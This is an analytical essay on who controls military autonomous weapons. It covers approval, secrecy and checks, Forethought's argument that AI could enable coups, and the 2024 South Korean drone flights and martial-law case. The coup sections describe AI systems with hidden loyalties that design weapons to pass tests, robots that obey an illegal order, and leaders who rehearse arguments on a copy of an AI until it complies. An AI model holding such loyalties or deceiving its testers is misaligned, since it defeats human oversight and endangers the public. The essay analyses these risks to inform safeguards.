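# Who controls military AI from the inside: authorisation, secrecy and the concentration of power over autonomous weapons

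## How a military decides to build, field and fire an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further action from a human operator. A fairly small number of ministers, officials and officers decide which of these weapons a country builds, who may use them and who may know about them. Control over the weapons depends on how those people share the decisions and whether anyone else can stop them. If enough of the decisions fall to the same few people, they could build and command such weapons on their own.

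### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An operator switches on an autonomous weapon, usually within limits that a commander has set. Software compares data from the weapon's sensors with a stored description of the target, and the weapon attacks when the two match. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the operator may therefore not know exactly which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. None of this requires artificial intelligence. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* counts it as arguably autonomous under the US definition. The V2U, a Russian drone from 2025, can reportedly use AI to find and attack targets with no operator involved.

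A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because its pilot, who may sit thousands of kilometres away, picks the target and fires. Software that only sifts surveillance data and produces a list of recommended targets also falls outside it, because an officer decides whether to attack and with what. But an officer who approves a long list quickly may add little judgement of her own. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), asks states to reduce this "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine's output.

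The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) classifies weapons by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as some guided missiles, attacks a target or specific group of targets that its operator has selected. A supervised autonomous weapon can begin an attack on its own, but its operator watches and can halt it. A fully autonomous weapon doesn't need anyone to watch it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, gives the common shorthand for the three types, a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Supervised weapons still count as autonomous because the official definition, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes in full, includes weapons that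 operators can override but that need no further input from them. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 edition of the policy dropped the word "human" before "operator", though it defines an operator as a person.

People disagree about where selection by a human ends. Just Security gives the hypothetical case of a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a particular tank formation, which scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, so the drones search the area for individual tanks. Just Security finds no clear answer in the Pentagon's definitions as to whether an operator has still selected the targets. In September 2026, shortly before delegates adopted their final report, the chair of the UN group said that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, according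 to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. If they name only a class of target and leave the system to choose within it, the weapon is autonomous. A weapon sent to attack "any armoured vehicle" is therefore autonomous under this test. The test doesn't clearly resolve the case of the scattered tanks, because humans picked the formation but the drones must work out which tanks belonged to it.

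A harder dispute is whether a weapon counts as autonomous if it could act alone but its owner does not let it. The American company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can recognise and track targets by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on whether to attack. The UN chair's test would count a drone that can do the whole job as autonomous, because the test considers only what a system can do. Just Security leans the other way and treats the choice to let a weapon act as part of what makes it autonomous. Outsiders often cannot tell what the owner chose. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described how a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, was used in Libya, where it reportedly attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, but its manufacturer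 disputes that.

This dispute matters for control because, if only a standing order keeps a human in the decision, whoever can rewrite the order can turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one overnight, with no new hardware. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) forbids US commanders to do this without specific approval from senior officials, so the power rests with those officials. The policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and American officials have deliberately kept "appropriate" flexible. It does not require a human to approve each attack, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treats that supposed requirement as a myth.

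No treaty sets a firmer rule. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The month before, though, 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN resolution. The general laws of war already apply, and they require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. But each country decides for itself how many officials must approve an autonomous weapon, and which ones.

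### Three decisions

A military makes three decisions before an autonomous weapon attacks anyone: to develop it, to field it (issue it to units for real operations) and to use force with it. Job titles differ between democracies. The American arrangements are a convenient example because the Pentagon has published them.

Development usually starts when an armed service states a need, such as a drone that can keep attacking after an enemy has jammed its radio link. Acquisition officials, who buy equipment, turn the need into a specification and a contract. A minister or senior official approves the project, and the legislature funds it. Lawyers check at this stage whether the country could lawfully use the weapon. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, in a note for a March 2026 briefing listed by UNODA (the UN's disarmament office), describes procurement as the phase in which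 officials specify how humans and machine will interact. If the contract doesn't require a working off-switch, adding one at the testing stage will mean redesigning the weapon. In the United States, certain autonomous weapons also need approval from top Pentagon officials, known as senior review, before formal development and again before fielding.

International negotiators have moved away from regulating this early stage. Under the UN group's December 2025 draft, states were to take its prohibitions into account when designing, developing and using autonomous weapons. The final report of September 2026 omits the references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

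The decision to field a weapon depends largely on tests. During development, engineers check that the weapon meets its specification. Operational testers, who work independently of the office that developed it, then try it under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt and try to fool it. Under US policy, they need to find out whether the weapon completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and whether it breaks off or asks the operator for input when it cannot. The armed service certifies that it has trained the operators, and senior officials then decide whether units may have the weapon. Their approval covers the weapon as tested, which is a limitation with software because new algorithms or a new set of targets can in effect produce a different weapon. US policy calls for fresh testing after changes, and for a fresh senior review if the weapon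 now differs substantially from the approved version.

Decisions to use force pass through the chain of command, the line of officials and officers through which lawful orders travel. Political leaders decide whether to fight and approve the rules of engagement, which tell forces when they may open fire. Commanders plan attacks with legal advisers, and operators carry them out. A person using a rifle or a remotely piloted drone looks at a target and decides whether to fire. With an autonomous weapon, the last human choice comes earlier, when a commander sets the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and an operator activates the weapon. The GGE on LAWS draft lists those limits as means of human control and places legal duties on states and individuals, not machines. The people who set the limits therefore remain responsible, even though they may never see the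 target.

Governments are still arguing about how much of that choice to keep. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials were considering in June 2026 whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that Luke Pollard, the defence readiness minister, has told Parliament that there must be human involvement in the use of weapons that detect, select and engage targets. These positions are compatible because "human involvement" is a much looser requirement than a human choosing each target. A commander could satisfy it by drawing a box on a map and letting the weapon choose targets inside it.

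### How control narrows

Power over these weapons can concentrate because fewer people need to approve them or because fewer people can find out about them. A ministry concentrates approval when it removes a required signature, lets one official waive a review, or puts the buyer, the tester and the commander under the same boss. It restricts knowledge when it classifies a programme, stops publishing its rules or shortens the access list. Either can happen alone, as when five officials must sign for a secret weapon or a single minister approves one publicly. The danger is greatest when both happen, because people cannot object to a decision they do not know about, and those who know but have no say in it can only complain.

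Officials classify information according to the damage its disclosure would do; the main US levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. To read it, a person needs a security clearance at that level, which follows a background check, and a "need-to-know", meaning that whoever holds the information must judge that the person requires it for official work. Some programmes, such as US special access programmes, admit only named people. These restrictions help protect weapons, since an enemy who learns how a weapon recognises its targets can learn to deceive it. But they also give the people who run a programme considerable say over which lawyers, testers and inspectors know about it. Officials can also withhold unclassified documents. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 and neither announced nor published the new text, which was unclassified; NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger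 Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carried the Bloomberg News report that revealed the change.

### The checks

Before a weapon is fielded, a second official can refuse to sign the approval, independent testers can report that the weapon fails, and legal advisers can warn that using it would break the law. Test results and legal advice carry less weight if the person in charge may overrule them. A required signature is a stronger check than advice, provided that neither signatory owes their job to the other.

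Inspectors, legislatures, courts and the press mostly work after the event. Inspectors examine files and interview staff from inside the ministry. Legislators control the money and can demand reports. US law, according to the Congressional Research Service, requires the Pentagon to report to Congress's defence committees every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Courts can rule an order or a programme unlawful, but only when somebody brings a case, and judges are often reluctant to second-guess military decisions. Journalists need a source or a document. All of these people have to learn of a decision before they can act on it, so secrecy hinders them more than it hinders a second signatory, who at least sees the document. The UN group's final report gives them little help. Human Rights Watch lists traceability among the references dropped from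 the report, and without traceable records an investigator may be unable to reconstruct how a weapon came to attack.

Suppliers and soldiers have a different sort of power, because they can withhold something the leadership needs. A company can decline to sell, or sell on conditions. In February 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out partly over the use of Anthropic's model in fully autonomous weapons. Soldiers in many democracies have a legal duty to disobey a plainly unlawful order. Autonomous weapons affect this check more directly than any other check, because a soldier can refuse to fire only if the weapon needs a soldier to fire it. Otherwise the refusal has to come from whoever plans the attack, activates the weapon, maintains it or writes its software.

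### Four questions

How far these checks hold in a particular case depends on who can approve, who can refuse, who finds out, and what happens to someone who refuses. The written rules settle each of these only in part, as an invented example shows.

A coastal country's navy wants an unmanned boat that can pick out and fire on enemy attack craft. The defence minister and the chief of defence must both sign before the navy may field it. In trials the boat twice selects a fishing vessel as a target, and the test office records this. The minister moves the project into a restricted programme that only eleven people can access, and the head of testing is not among them. The chief of defence, who has read the test report, refuses to sign. The minister retires him and promotes his deputy, who signs within the week.

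On paper, this boat needs the approval of both the minister and the chief of defence, but the minister chooses the chief and so can in practice approve it alone. The last chief refused and lost his post, and his successor knows why. The sailors who launch the boat could still refuse, but nobody has told them about the fishing vessels, so they have no reason to. Eleven people on the list know what is going on, as do the retired chief and a head of testing, but secrecy law forbids those two to talk. Parliament's defence committee sees only a budget line marked "coastal surveillance". If the law had required the military to report every failed test to the committee, or had kept the chief in office until the committee had heard his reasons, the minister would have needed many more people to stay silent.

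## The argument that AI could let a few people seize power

A ruler needs other people to carry out orders. Soldiers have to deploy and, if told to, fire; officials have to issue the paperwork; workers have to keep the economy going. Any of these groups can restrain a ruler by refusing, and even dictators must keep enough of them cooperating. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this restraint by letting a leader replace these people with machines that obey. They define an AI-enabled coup as a seizure of power in which AI systems do work that would otherwise need many cooperating people. They think a small group or even one person could carry one out, including in an established democracy.

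### How the argument runs

In a military coup, officers use their troops to remove the government. In a self-coup, someone who already holds office unlawfully seizes further power, often by weakening the courts and the legislature over several years. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says he thinks mature democracies resist military coups well and self-coups less well. His main example of a self-coup is Venezuela, which was a democracy for decades before its leaders dismantled the checks on their power. He says a US president would still struggle to get the army's active help with a self-coup, because American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal to it too.

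That obstacle could disappear once machines can do a soldier's job. The authors consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and that can also do physical work through robots. A developer could run a vast number of copies of such a system, day and night. Armed forces would be wary of giving it weapons, but they would also fear a rival automating first, so the authors expect them to deploy autonomous forces anyway, perhaps in a hurry during a crisis. Somebody then has to decide whom those forces obey, and if they obey one person, that person has an army without needing to persuade any soldiers.

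A coup does not require a large army. Forethought cites the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Forces that small succeed when no one else opposes them, and a few autonomous units might succeed in the same way.

People can also withhold their cooperation after a coup. Davidson told AXRP of a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because discontent was so widespread. A regime with enough AI workers could survive strikes by replacing the strikers, and could eventually replace the allies who helped it take power. This is partly why Davidson and his co-authors think an AI-enabled coup could last much longer than an ordinary one.

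### Three risk factors in a defence ministry

"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three risk factors: AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leader, AI with a secret loyalty, and exclusive access to powerful AI. A defence ministry could be exposed to all three.

The simplest route is to build military AI that is openly loyal to one leader. Forethought describes a scenario in which military officials, during a standoff with a rival power, buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots follow his orders, since he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order. In a real ministry, officials would probably decide which takes priority while writing the contract. The lawyers, engineers and buyers who read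 the specification would then be the last people able to object, and the soldiers who could once have refused an illegal order would never see it.

Nobody has to be planning a coup at that point. Davidson pointed out on the AXRP podcast that military drones have never checked whether an order was lawful before following it, so a president could present an obedient robot army as normal. He thinks the US Constitution was plainly meant to limit a president's control over the armed forces, but he isn't confident that its literal text would forbid such an army.

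A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition of an AI system to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI company the most likely culprit. In this scenario, the executive has the company's internal AI systems build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation, which passes it on to its successor. A defence contractor later uses one of these systems to design weapons. The defence ministry's operational testers find nothing wrong, because the system designed the weapons to pass their tests. By then the original tampering may be years old. Forethought distinguishes a secret loyalty from a "trojan", which changes a system's behaviour only on a few rare inputs, because a secretly loyal system would pursue the interests of the person or group it serves flexibly, even in unforeseen situations.

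On AXRP, Filan asked Davidson why arms manufacturers, who have always had plenty of weapons, don't stage coups. Davidson said he knew of no case and gave two reasons. A manufacturer needs soldiers to operate its weapons, and a military buys from several manufacturers, who would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers. If every manufacturer relied on the same company's AI to design its products, having several suppliers would offer little protection.

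Exclusive access means that a few people can use powerful AI that others cannot. This would look ordinary in a defence ministry, where officials routinely restrict dangerous capabilities for good reasons. Suppose only six officials have access to the best cyber system. They could search their own side's autonomous weapons for flaws, then disable some and take over the rest. Forethought notes that a handful of flaws might be enough if the weapons had been designed in a rush and shared much of their software.

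The same six officials might instead build their own force. Until now nobody could do this secretly, because it takes many workers and a lot of time. Automated design and manufacture would cut the number of people who had to know. Small weapons would also be easier to hide. A hundred thousand drones the size of a large beetle, at 16 cubic centimetres each, would fit into less than two cubic metres. The paper suggests that a head of state or senior officer could abuse procurement procedures to build a personal guard. This is its only military scenario that works even if the regular armed forces have not deployed autonomous weapons. Davidson is less sure that exclusive access alone would be enough. He told AXRP that the most obvious use of such access would be to get loyal systems into the armed forces, with AI advising on the politics and the engineering.

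### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose an illegal order has to pass through *n* people, any of whom can stop it, and each independently refuses with probability *p*. The chance that they all comply is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| People who can each stop the order | Each refuses with probability 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 51% |
| 14 | 87% | 49% | 4% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | almost 0 |

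A hundred people would almost certainly stop the order even if each would refuse only 5% of the time. Three such people would let it through 86% of the time, about 145 times as often as a hundred would. The leader can also choose three people much more carefully than a hundred. If he finds three loyalists who would each refuse only 1% of the time, his chance of success rises to 97%.

The formula assumes every person has a veto. This is true of officials who must all sign a document, but not of soldiers in a unit. If a hundred soldiers each refuse with probability 5% and the operation needs only ninety of them, it has about a 99% chance of going ahead. So automating the infantry might matter less than replacing the few people every order has to pass through, such as the officer who relays it or the technician who opens the data link.

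A thousand drones that run the same software and receive the same order will probably all make the same decision, so together they provide only one chance of refusal, whereas each of a thousand soldiers could refuse separately.

### Why soldiers don't decide independently

People also influence each other, which can greatly change the result. If the hundred people who each refuse with probability 5% always act together, the chance that they all comply rises from 0.6% to 95%, even though each person is as likely to refuse as before.

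Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014) explains why soldiers tend to move together in a coup. In Davidson's summary for AXRP, Singh holds that soldiers dread a bloody fight with colleagues and civilians and want to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Before a coup, soldiers who hate the government may still obey it because they expect others to arrest them if they don't. If they believe the army has switched sides, the same reasoning leads them to obey the plotters.

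A simple model, which is not Singh's own, shows how much this belief matters. A soldier thinks the coup will succeed with probability *q*. He loses *L* if he ends up on the losing side, and he loses *d* if he helps a coup he dislikes, whoever wins. His expected loss is (1 − *q*)*L* + *d* if he joins and *qL* if he resists, so he joins if *q* is above 1/2 + *d*/(2*L*). If *d* is a fifth of *L*, he joins once he thinks the coup has more than a 60% chance. A radio broadcast that convincingly raises *q* from 40% to 70% will make him join, along with everyone else who shares his estimate and his feelings. A soldier will resist however certain the coup looks only if *d* is greater than *L*.

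Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable. They seize the radio station and announce that the old government has fallen, without exaggerating so much that nobody believes them. They occupy well-known buildings. According to AXRP, another common tactic is to gather the senior commanders and declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup. Some have agreed and others have been vague, but when nobody objects, each takes the silence as evidence that the rest support it. A tenth of an army can then defeat a majority that would have preferred the old government, because the majority cannot safely meet to compare views. An early, visible refusal can tip the others towards resistance, so its timing may matter more than how many people privately disapprove. South Korean soldiers, for example, did not carry through a martial-law order in 2024.

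Autonomous weapons would help a plotter in this contest of expectations because he would start with a force he could be sure of, and everyone else would know it. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed with only 10% of a military's AI systems secretly loyal to the plotter if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Forethought also imagines officers hacking an AI adviser used by most of the military so that it tells all its users at once that the army already backs the coup. Under Singh's theory, human troops may desert a plotter as soon as he seems to be losing, but loyal drones would keep fighting, so the opposition would have to defeat them physically. The plotter's one disadvantage is that he couldn't use a bluff to win over machines loyal to somebody else.

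### Objections

Weapons need fuel, charged batteries, spare parts and data links, and the people who provide these could refuse. One reply is that the argument concerns AI that does physical work as well, but this only restates the argument's assumption. The objection has force for a less advanced military, although it depends on timing. A coup can be over in a night, while a strike by mechanics might take weeks to ground a fleet that is already fuelled and armed. Network operators could cut the data link at once, but militaries want autonomous weapons partly because they keep working without one. Support staff are therefore better placed to stop a long occupation than a quick seizure of power.

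Most countries also have several armed bodies, such as separate services, police forces and reserves, that could fight back. Davidson accepted in his AXRP interview that a third of an army could not defeat the other two-thirds if those two-thirds all knew they were on the same side, but he argued that they often don't know. Rival forces are therefore a much stronger check if they have their own commanders and communications, so that one false message or hack can't paralyse them all.

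Filan asked why other people wouldn't use their own AI to stop the plot. If the plotters have exclusive access to better AI, other people's AI is too weak to stop them. In the case of an openly loyal army, Davidson answered that the government controls the hardware. Its opponents may have equally capable software, but they can't install it on the government's robots.

The argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts, which is probably its most disputable part. Davidson and his co-authors wrote in April 2025 that all three risk factors needed AI much more advanced than existed then, and that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible within five or ten years. The risk factors don't depend on it equally. A small group could hardly design and build an army in secret without extraordinary AI. An openly loyal robot army needs no brilliant strategist, as Davidson told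 AXRP, because getting the robots to obey is an obvious plan. But it does need robots that can hold a building, guard prisoners and turn back a crowd without a massacre. A radar-hunting drone like the Harpy can do none of this. Autonomous weapons of that kind could help a plotter threaten or kill opponents, but he would still need people for much of the work.

A further difficulty with secret loyalties is that a real military would have hundreds of different AI systems in hundreds of kinds of equipment, not identical robot soldiers running one program. A company would have to keep hidden control over all of it while contractors reviewed the designs and security staff looked for foreign sabotage. Davidson raised this problem himself, and told AXRP that keeping such control might turn out to be impossible. The problem hardly affects a head of state who demands loyalty openly, since he doesn't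 need to hide it.

Filan suggested another reason for a company to hesitate. An executive who gives an AI system a hidden loyalty has learned that such systems can hide their goals, so he should worry that this one is hiding goals of its own. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could keep stricter tests that it had never trained the system to pass. But he conceded that a plotter would need to deploy the system in the armed forces faster than his competitors deployed theirs, and that an executive who feared losing control of it might hold back.

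Finally, AI systems might refuse to take part in a coup. The authors don't expect these systems to be unconditionally loyal by default, and they expect considerable pressure to make military systems obey the law, but they doubt that the systems would reliably refuse. A developer has to decide in advance what a system should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal. An AI system is also easier to deceive than a person on the spot, because it usually knows less about the situation. Forethought adds that a leader with enough computing power could try thousands of arguments on a private copy of the system, then use one that persuaded it to go along with a coup. He couldn't rehearse like this with a human general, who may report him after the first attempt. The protection offered by a system's ability to refuse therefore depends on who can retrain it or test arguments on a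 copy.

### How likely it is, and what has already happened

Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high". When Filan asked for the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, Davidson said 10%, which he described as "very made up", and gave no date for it. He thought some of the conditions were fairly likely, such as very few companies developing the most powerful AI. He was less sure that somebody would take an egregious step, such as creating a secret loyalty, or that the scheme would then work. If these two uncertain steps have a 40% chance each, the chance of both is 16%, so he settled on roughly 10%. He also wondered whether the number should be higher, since a coup could come from either a company or a president. He told AXRP that the risk was very large in countries that are already autocratic, such as China and Russia, where the leader has much less left to seize. These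 estimates are one researcher's judgement, and there is no set of past cases from which to calculate a rate.

The strength of the evidence varies from step to step. Small groups have seized countries, and elected leaders have dismantled democracies from within. Researchers have trained AI models to conceal their goals, although the authors wrote in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to detect. The most important step is the replacement of so many soldiers by machines that human refusal could no longer prevent a takeover. The authors support this step with scenarios and reasoning rather than actual cases.

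Research on AI that governments already use suggests that human checks can fail well before then. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six systems from countries ranging from the United States to China, including facial-recognition vans in Britain and Lavender, an Israeli military system. None was involved in a coup. The researchers relied on public documents about often secretive projects, so their account has gaps. They had expected democracies and autocracies to differ sharply, but found the same enabling features in both. One was that operators complied so poorly with safeguards that human oversight meant nothing in practice. In the arithmetic above, a ministry could have a hundred reviewers on paper and almost none who would stop an order.

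Sania and colleagues also found that systems run centrally by executive authorities, particularly in security and military institutions, often escaped formal oversight, which fits the worry about concentrated control. But systems split among many organisations had a similar problem, because responsibility was spread so widely that it was hard to hold anyone to account.

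## South Korea, 2024: a secret drone operation and a martial-law order that soldiers did not carry through

In the autumn of 2024, a small South Korean unit secretly flew drones over Pyongyang, the North Korean capital. On 3 December, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which voted the order down within hours. A trial court and an appeal court have since found that Yoon approved the flights to create the conditions for martial law. He denies this and is still fighting most of the cases against him.

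These drones dropped propaganda leaflets and did not select or attack targets, so they were not AI weapons. The case is useful because investigators have questioned officers at nearly every level about two secret plans. The drone operation, which needed few people, went ahead over the objections of senior officers, but much of the large force needed to impose martial law held back.

### The flights over Pyongyang

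The Drone Operations Command flew the drones. South Korea created it in September 2023 to manage drones jointly for the army, navy and air force, after North Korean drones had crossed into the airspace around Seoul. Critics soon complained that it duplicated the work of front-line units, according to the Korea Herald's *Drone command faces disbandment*.

In October 2024, North Korea accused the South of using drones to drop leaflets over Pyongyang three times. The defence ministry in Seoul rejected the claim, then said a few hours later that it could neither confirm nor deny it, according to DW. North Korea threatened to retaliate and told artillery units near the border to prepare to fire, but it did not attack. Prosecutors say the South used more than ten drones in October and November, according to JURIST's *South Korea prosecutors seek 30-year sentence for ex-president*.

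Accounts of who ordered the flights have changed. Asia News Network's *From Pyongyang drone flights to Marine’s death, special probes turn sights* reports that military witnesses first told investigators that Yoon had personally instructed the drone commander, Major General Kim Yong-dae. They said Yoon had bypassed both the defence ministry and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the headquarters that directs South Korean operations. In June 2026, the Seoul Central District Court found instead that the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had planned and directed the flights and that Yoon had approved them.

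The Joint Chiefs knew about the plan. Soon after taking office in September 2024, the minister told their head of operations, Lieutenant General Lee Seung-o, to send drones into the North. Lee reportedly replied that circumstances did not justify it. Officers kept objecting after news broke that a drone had crashed near Pyongyang, but the minister ordered more flights. The Dong-Ilbo's *Court links drone operation to martial law* (2026) reports that the court found the operation bypassed the standing committee of the National Security Council, where senior ministers and officials would normally have discussed it. The Dong-Ilbo's *尹锡悦因“无人机平壤行动”一审获刑30年* (2026), an editorial, says the drone command sent its plan straight to the president's office, outside the military's reporting system.

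It is less clear who knew about the operation before September. Financial News reports that the drone commander's side says he told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the previous defence minister about it in June and July 2024, but that military witnesses contradict one another. If that is true, the idea predated Kim Yong-hyun's time as minister, and more people in senior posts had a chance to question it.

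The unit seems to have involved fewer people as the flights went on. In July 2025, Boo Seung-chan, a lawmaker from the Democratic Party, by then in power, described a recording in which a serving officer said that the drone commander gave the first mission to battalion commanders he trusted, then involved fewer people as pressure from Yoon and the minister grew. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported this as an allegation, along with the suggestion that the commander knew the flights were abnormal. According to the newspaper's *윤석열 ‘징역 30년’ 중형 선고 이유 보니···“정치적 목적으로 무인기 보내 국민 배반”*, the trial court thought he probably did not know their real purpose and counted this in his favour. Both could be true, because a commander can see that an order is irregular without knowing what it is for. The people launching his drones would have known even less, and could hardly have refused to help prepare for martial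 law if they thought they were responding to North Korea.

The military's own security service also helped keep the operation secret. When a drone crashed on the southern side of the border on 12 October, Yeo In-hyung, who ran the Defense Counterintelligence Command, recognised it as South Korean and had his people collect the aircraft and the photographs of it, according to prosecutors. The court convicted him of charges that included the cover-up. The operation was less well protected from North Korea. According to The Dong-Ilbo's *법원 “北서 오물풍선 안보낼때 드론 작전, 도발 대응 아니다”* (2026), the drone command had not properly fitted the state encryption equipment meant to protect its drones from hacking, and the court held that a crashed drone could therefore reveal its route and launch point. North Korea could broadcast news of the flights while South Korean lawmakers could not get their own ministry to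 confirm them. NK News' *ROK military chief defends refusal to confirm drone intrusion into North Korea* (2025) reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs was still defending that silence on national security grounds in January 2025.

The objections had some effect. The trial court said there might have been more flights, and perhaps an armed clash, if the Joint Chiefs had not suspected the minister's motives and stalled. The court was judging a hypothetical, but its view fits the record of a headquarters that could slow the minister but had no power to stop him.

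### The evidence about motive

Yoon says he neither ordered nor approved the flights and learned the details only after his trial began. He also calls the flights a legitimate response to the thousands of balloons carrying rubbish that North Korea had floated across the border since about May 2024. The trial court rejected the second argument largely because the minister kept ordering flights between 25 October and 17 November, when North Korea launched no balloons.

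Some of the evidence for a political motive came from notes Yeo had typed into his phone. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon, ex-military officials indicted for allegedly provoking North to justify martial law* quotes one as "We must create instability or seize the opportunity when it arises". The court also relied on a November 2024 meeting at which Noh Sang-won, a retired intelligence commander, told serving officers that a response to the balloons could bring on something like martial law, and that they would then have a job to do at the National Election Commission. The court reasoned that Yoon had been telling the minister and Yeo since March 2024 that he needed emergency powers, so the minister had no reason to hide the flights from him.

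That last step is an inference. A criminal lawyer quoted in The Chosun Ilbo's *平壌無人機潜入 尹前大統領に懲役30年* (2026) said the evidence seemed too weak to prove clearly that Yoon had ordered or approved the flights to bring about martial law. The case against the minister looks stronger because there are witnesses to the orders he gave.

On 4 December 2026, the Seoul High Court cut the sentences but agreed with the trial court about the motive. It held that Yoon approved the operation to prepare for martial law and thought he could use his authority as commander-in-chief "for political gains", according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The judges read the crime of "benefiting the enemy" more narrowly than the trial court had, requiring actual damage to military interests and not just a risk of it. They still found such damage,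 according to Mediafax's *Fostul președinte al Coreei de Sud, condamnat la 23 de ani* (2026), which draws on Reuters. Mediafax also reports that the court found the flights endangered lives, but Shin and Lee's *Court cuts Yoon’s sentence to 23 years in case over alleged plot* reports that it found too little evidence of that.

### The night of 3 December

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or comparable national emergency, after the Cabinet has deliberated. The president must lift it if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demands it.

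The Cabinet delayed Yoon by only minutes. He called 11 members to his office shortly before he went on television, and several, including the prime minister, later testified that he just told them what he had decided. He summoned nine others too late or not at all. He then falsified the official proclamation to hide the lapse and later destroyed it. The Supreme Court upheld these findings in July 2026, making them final, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

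Yoon announced martial law at about 10.30 p.m. A decree then banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. Prosecutors later counted roughly 1,600 soldiers and 3,100 police officers in the operation, most of whom had learned of martial law that evening. Armed soldiers and police blockaded the Assembly, and some special-forces troops broke into the main building. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, found that he had told the special-forces commander to break down the doors and drag out the people inside, because there did not yet seem to be enough lawmakers for a vote. Yoon disputes this.

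Enough lawmakers got through the blockade to pass a motion lifting martial law. The motion needed 151 votes, and at about 1 a.m. all 190 lawmakers present voted for it. Yoon's Cabinet formally ended martial law at around 4.30 a.m., about six hours after it began.

### How officers held back

Few soldiers openly refused orders that night. Most went where their commanders sent them, and the officers who obstructed the operation mainly did so by asking questions, waiting or failing to pass on an order.

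Kim Moon-sang, a colonel in the command that defends the capital, controlled clearance to fly over central Seoul. The special forces' request to fly helicopters there gave no purpose, so he held them back for about 40 minutes, until army headquarters approved the flight. Another colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, told the Constitutional Court that his commander had ordered him to bring lawmakers out of the building. Cho said he told the commander that his unit could not do this alone, and told the troops following behind to wait on the far side of a bridge. Kim Hyung-gi, a special-forces battalion commander, testified at Yoon's criminal trial that he had received a similar order and did not pass it on to his men.

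Kim Myung-soo, the country's highest-ranking officer and chairman of the Joint Chiefs at the time, apparently did much less. Prosecutors indicted him in July 2026, alleging that he knew the deployment was unlawful, took no action as troops entered the Assembly and helped to set up a martial-law command. The Korea Times' *Special counsel indicts ex-JCS chief over martial law involvement* (2026) describes testimony that aides warned him several times that the declaration was flawed and that the troops should withdraw. Legal experts also advised him that command stayed with the Joint Chiefs even under martial law. Kim says the defence minister took control of the troops and sidelined him. If the prosecutors are right, the officer best placed to refuse had the authority and legal advice to do so but let the operation continue.

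The Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to resistance by citizens and to soldiers and police carrying out their duties passively. The officers' accounts of their motives should be treated with some caution, because they gave them after martial law had failed, when reluctance had become a legal defence. Their actions are easier to check, because whether a helicopter was late or a column stood still does not depend on those accounts.

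Poor preparation probably also contributed to the martial-law order's failure. Yoon had to keep the plan from most of the people he needed, so many officers were working out what their orders meant while they were supposed to be carrying them out. The drone flights did not have this problem, because a few people could prepare them over several weeks. Officers on 3 December also had little reason to assume that everyone else was complying, which, according to the coordination theory of coups, made it less dangerous to hold back.

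### Where the cases stand

Three cases against Yoon had produced judgments by early December 2026.

| Case | Latest judgment | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
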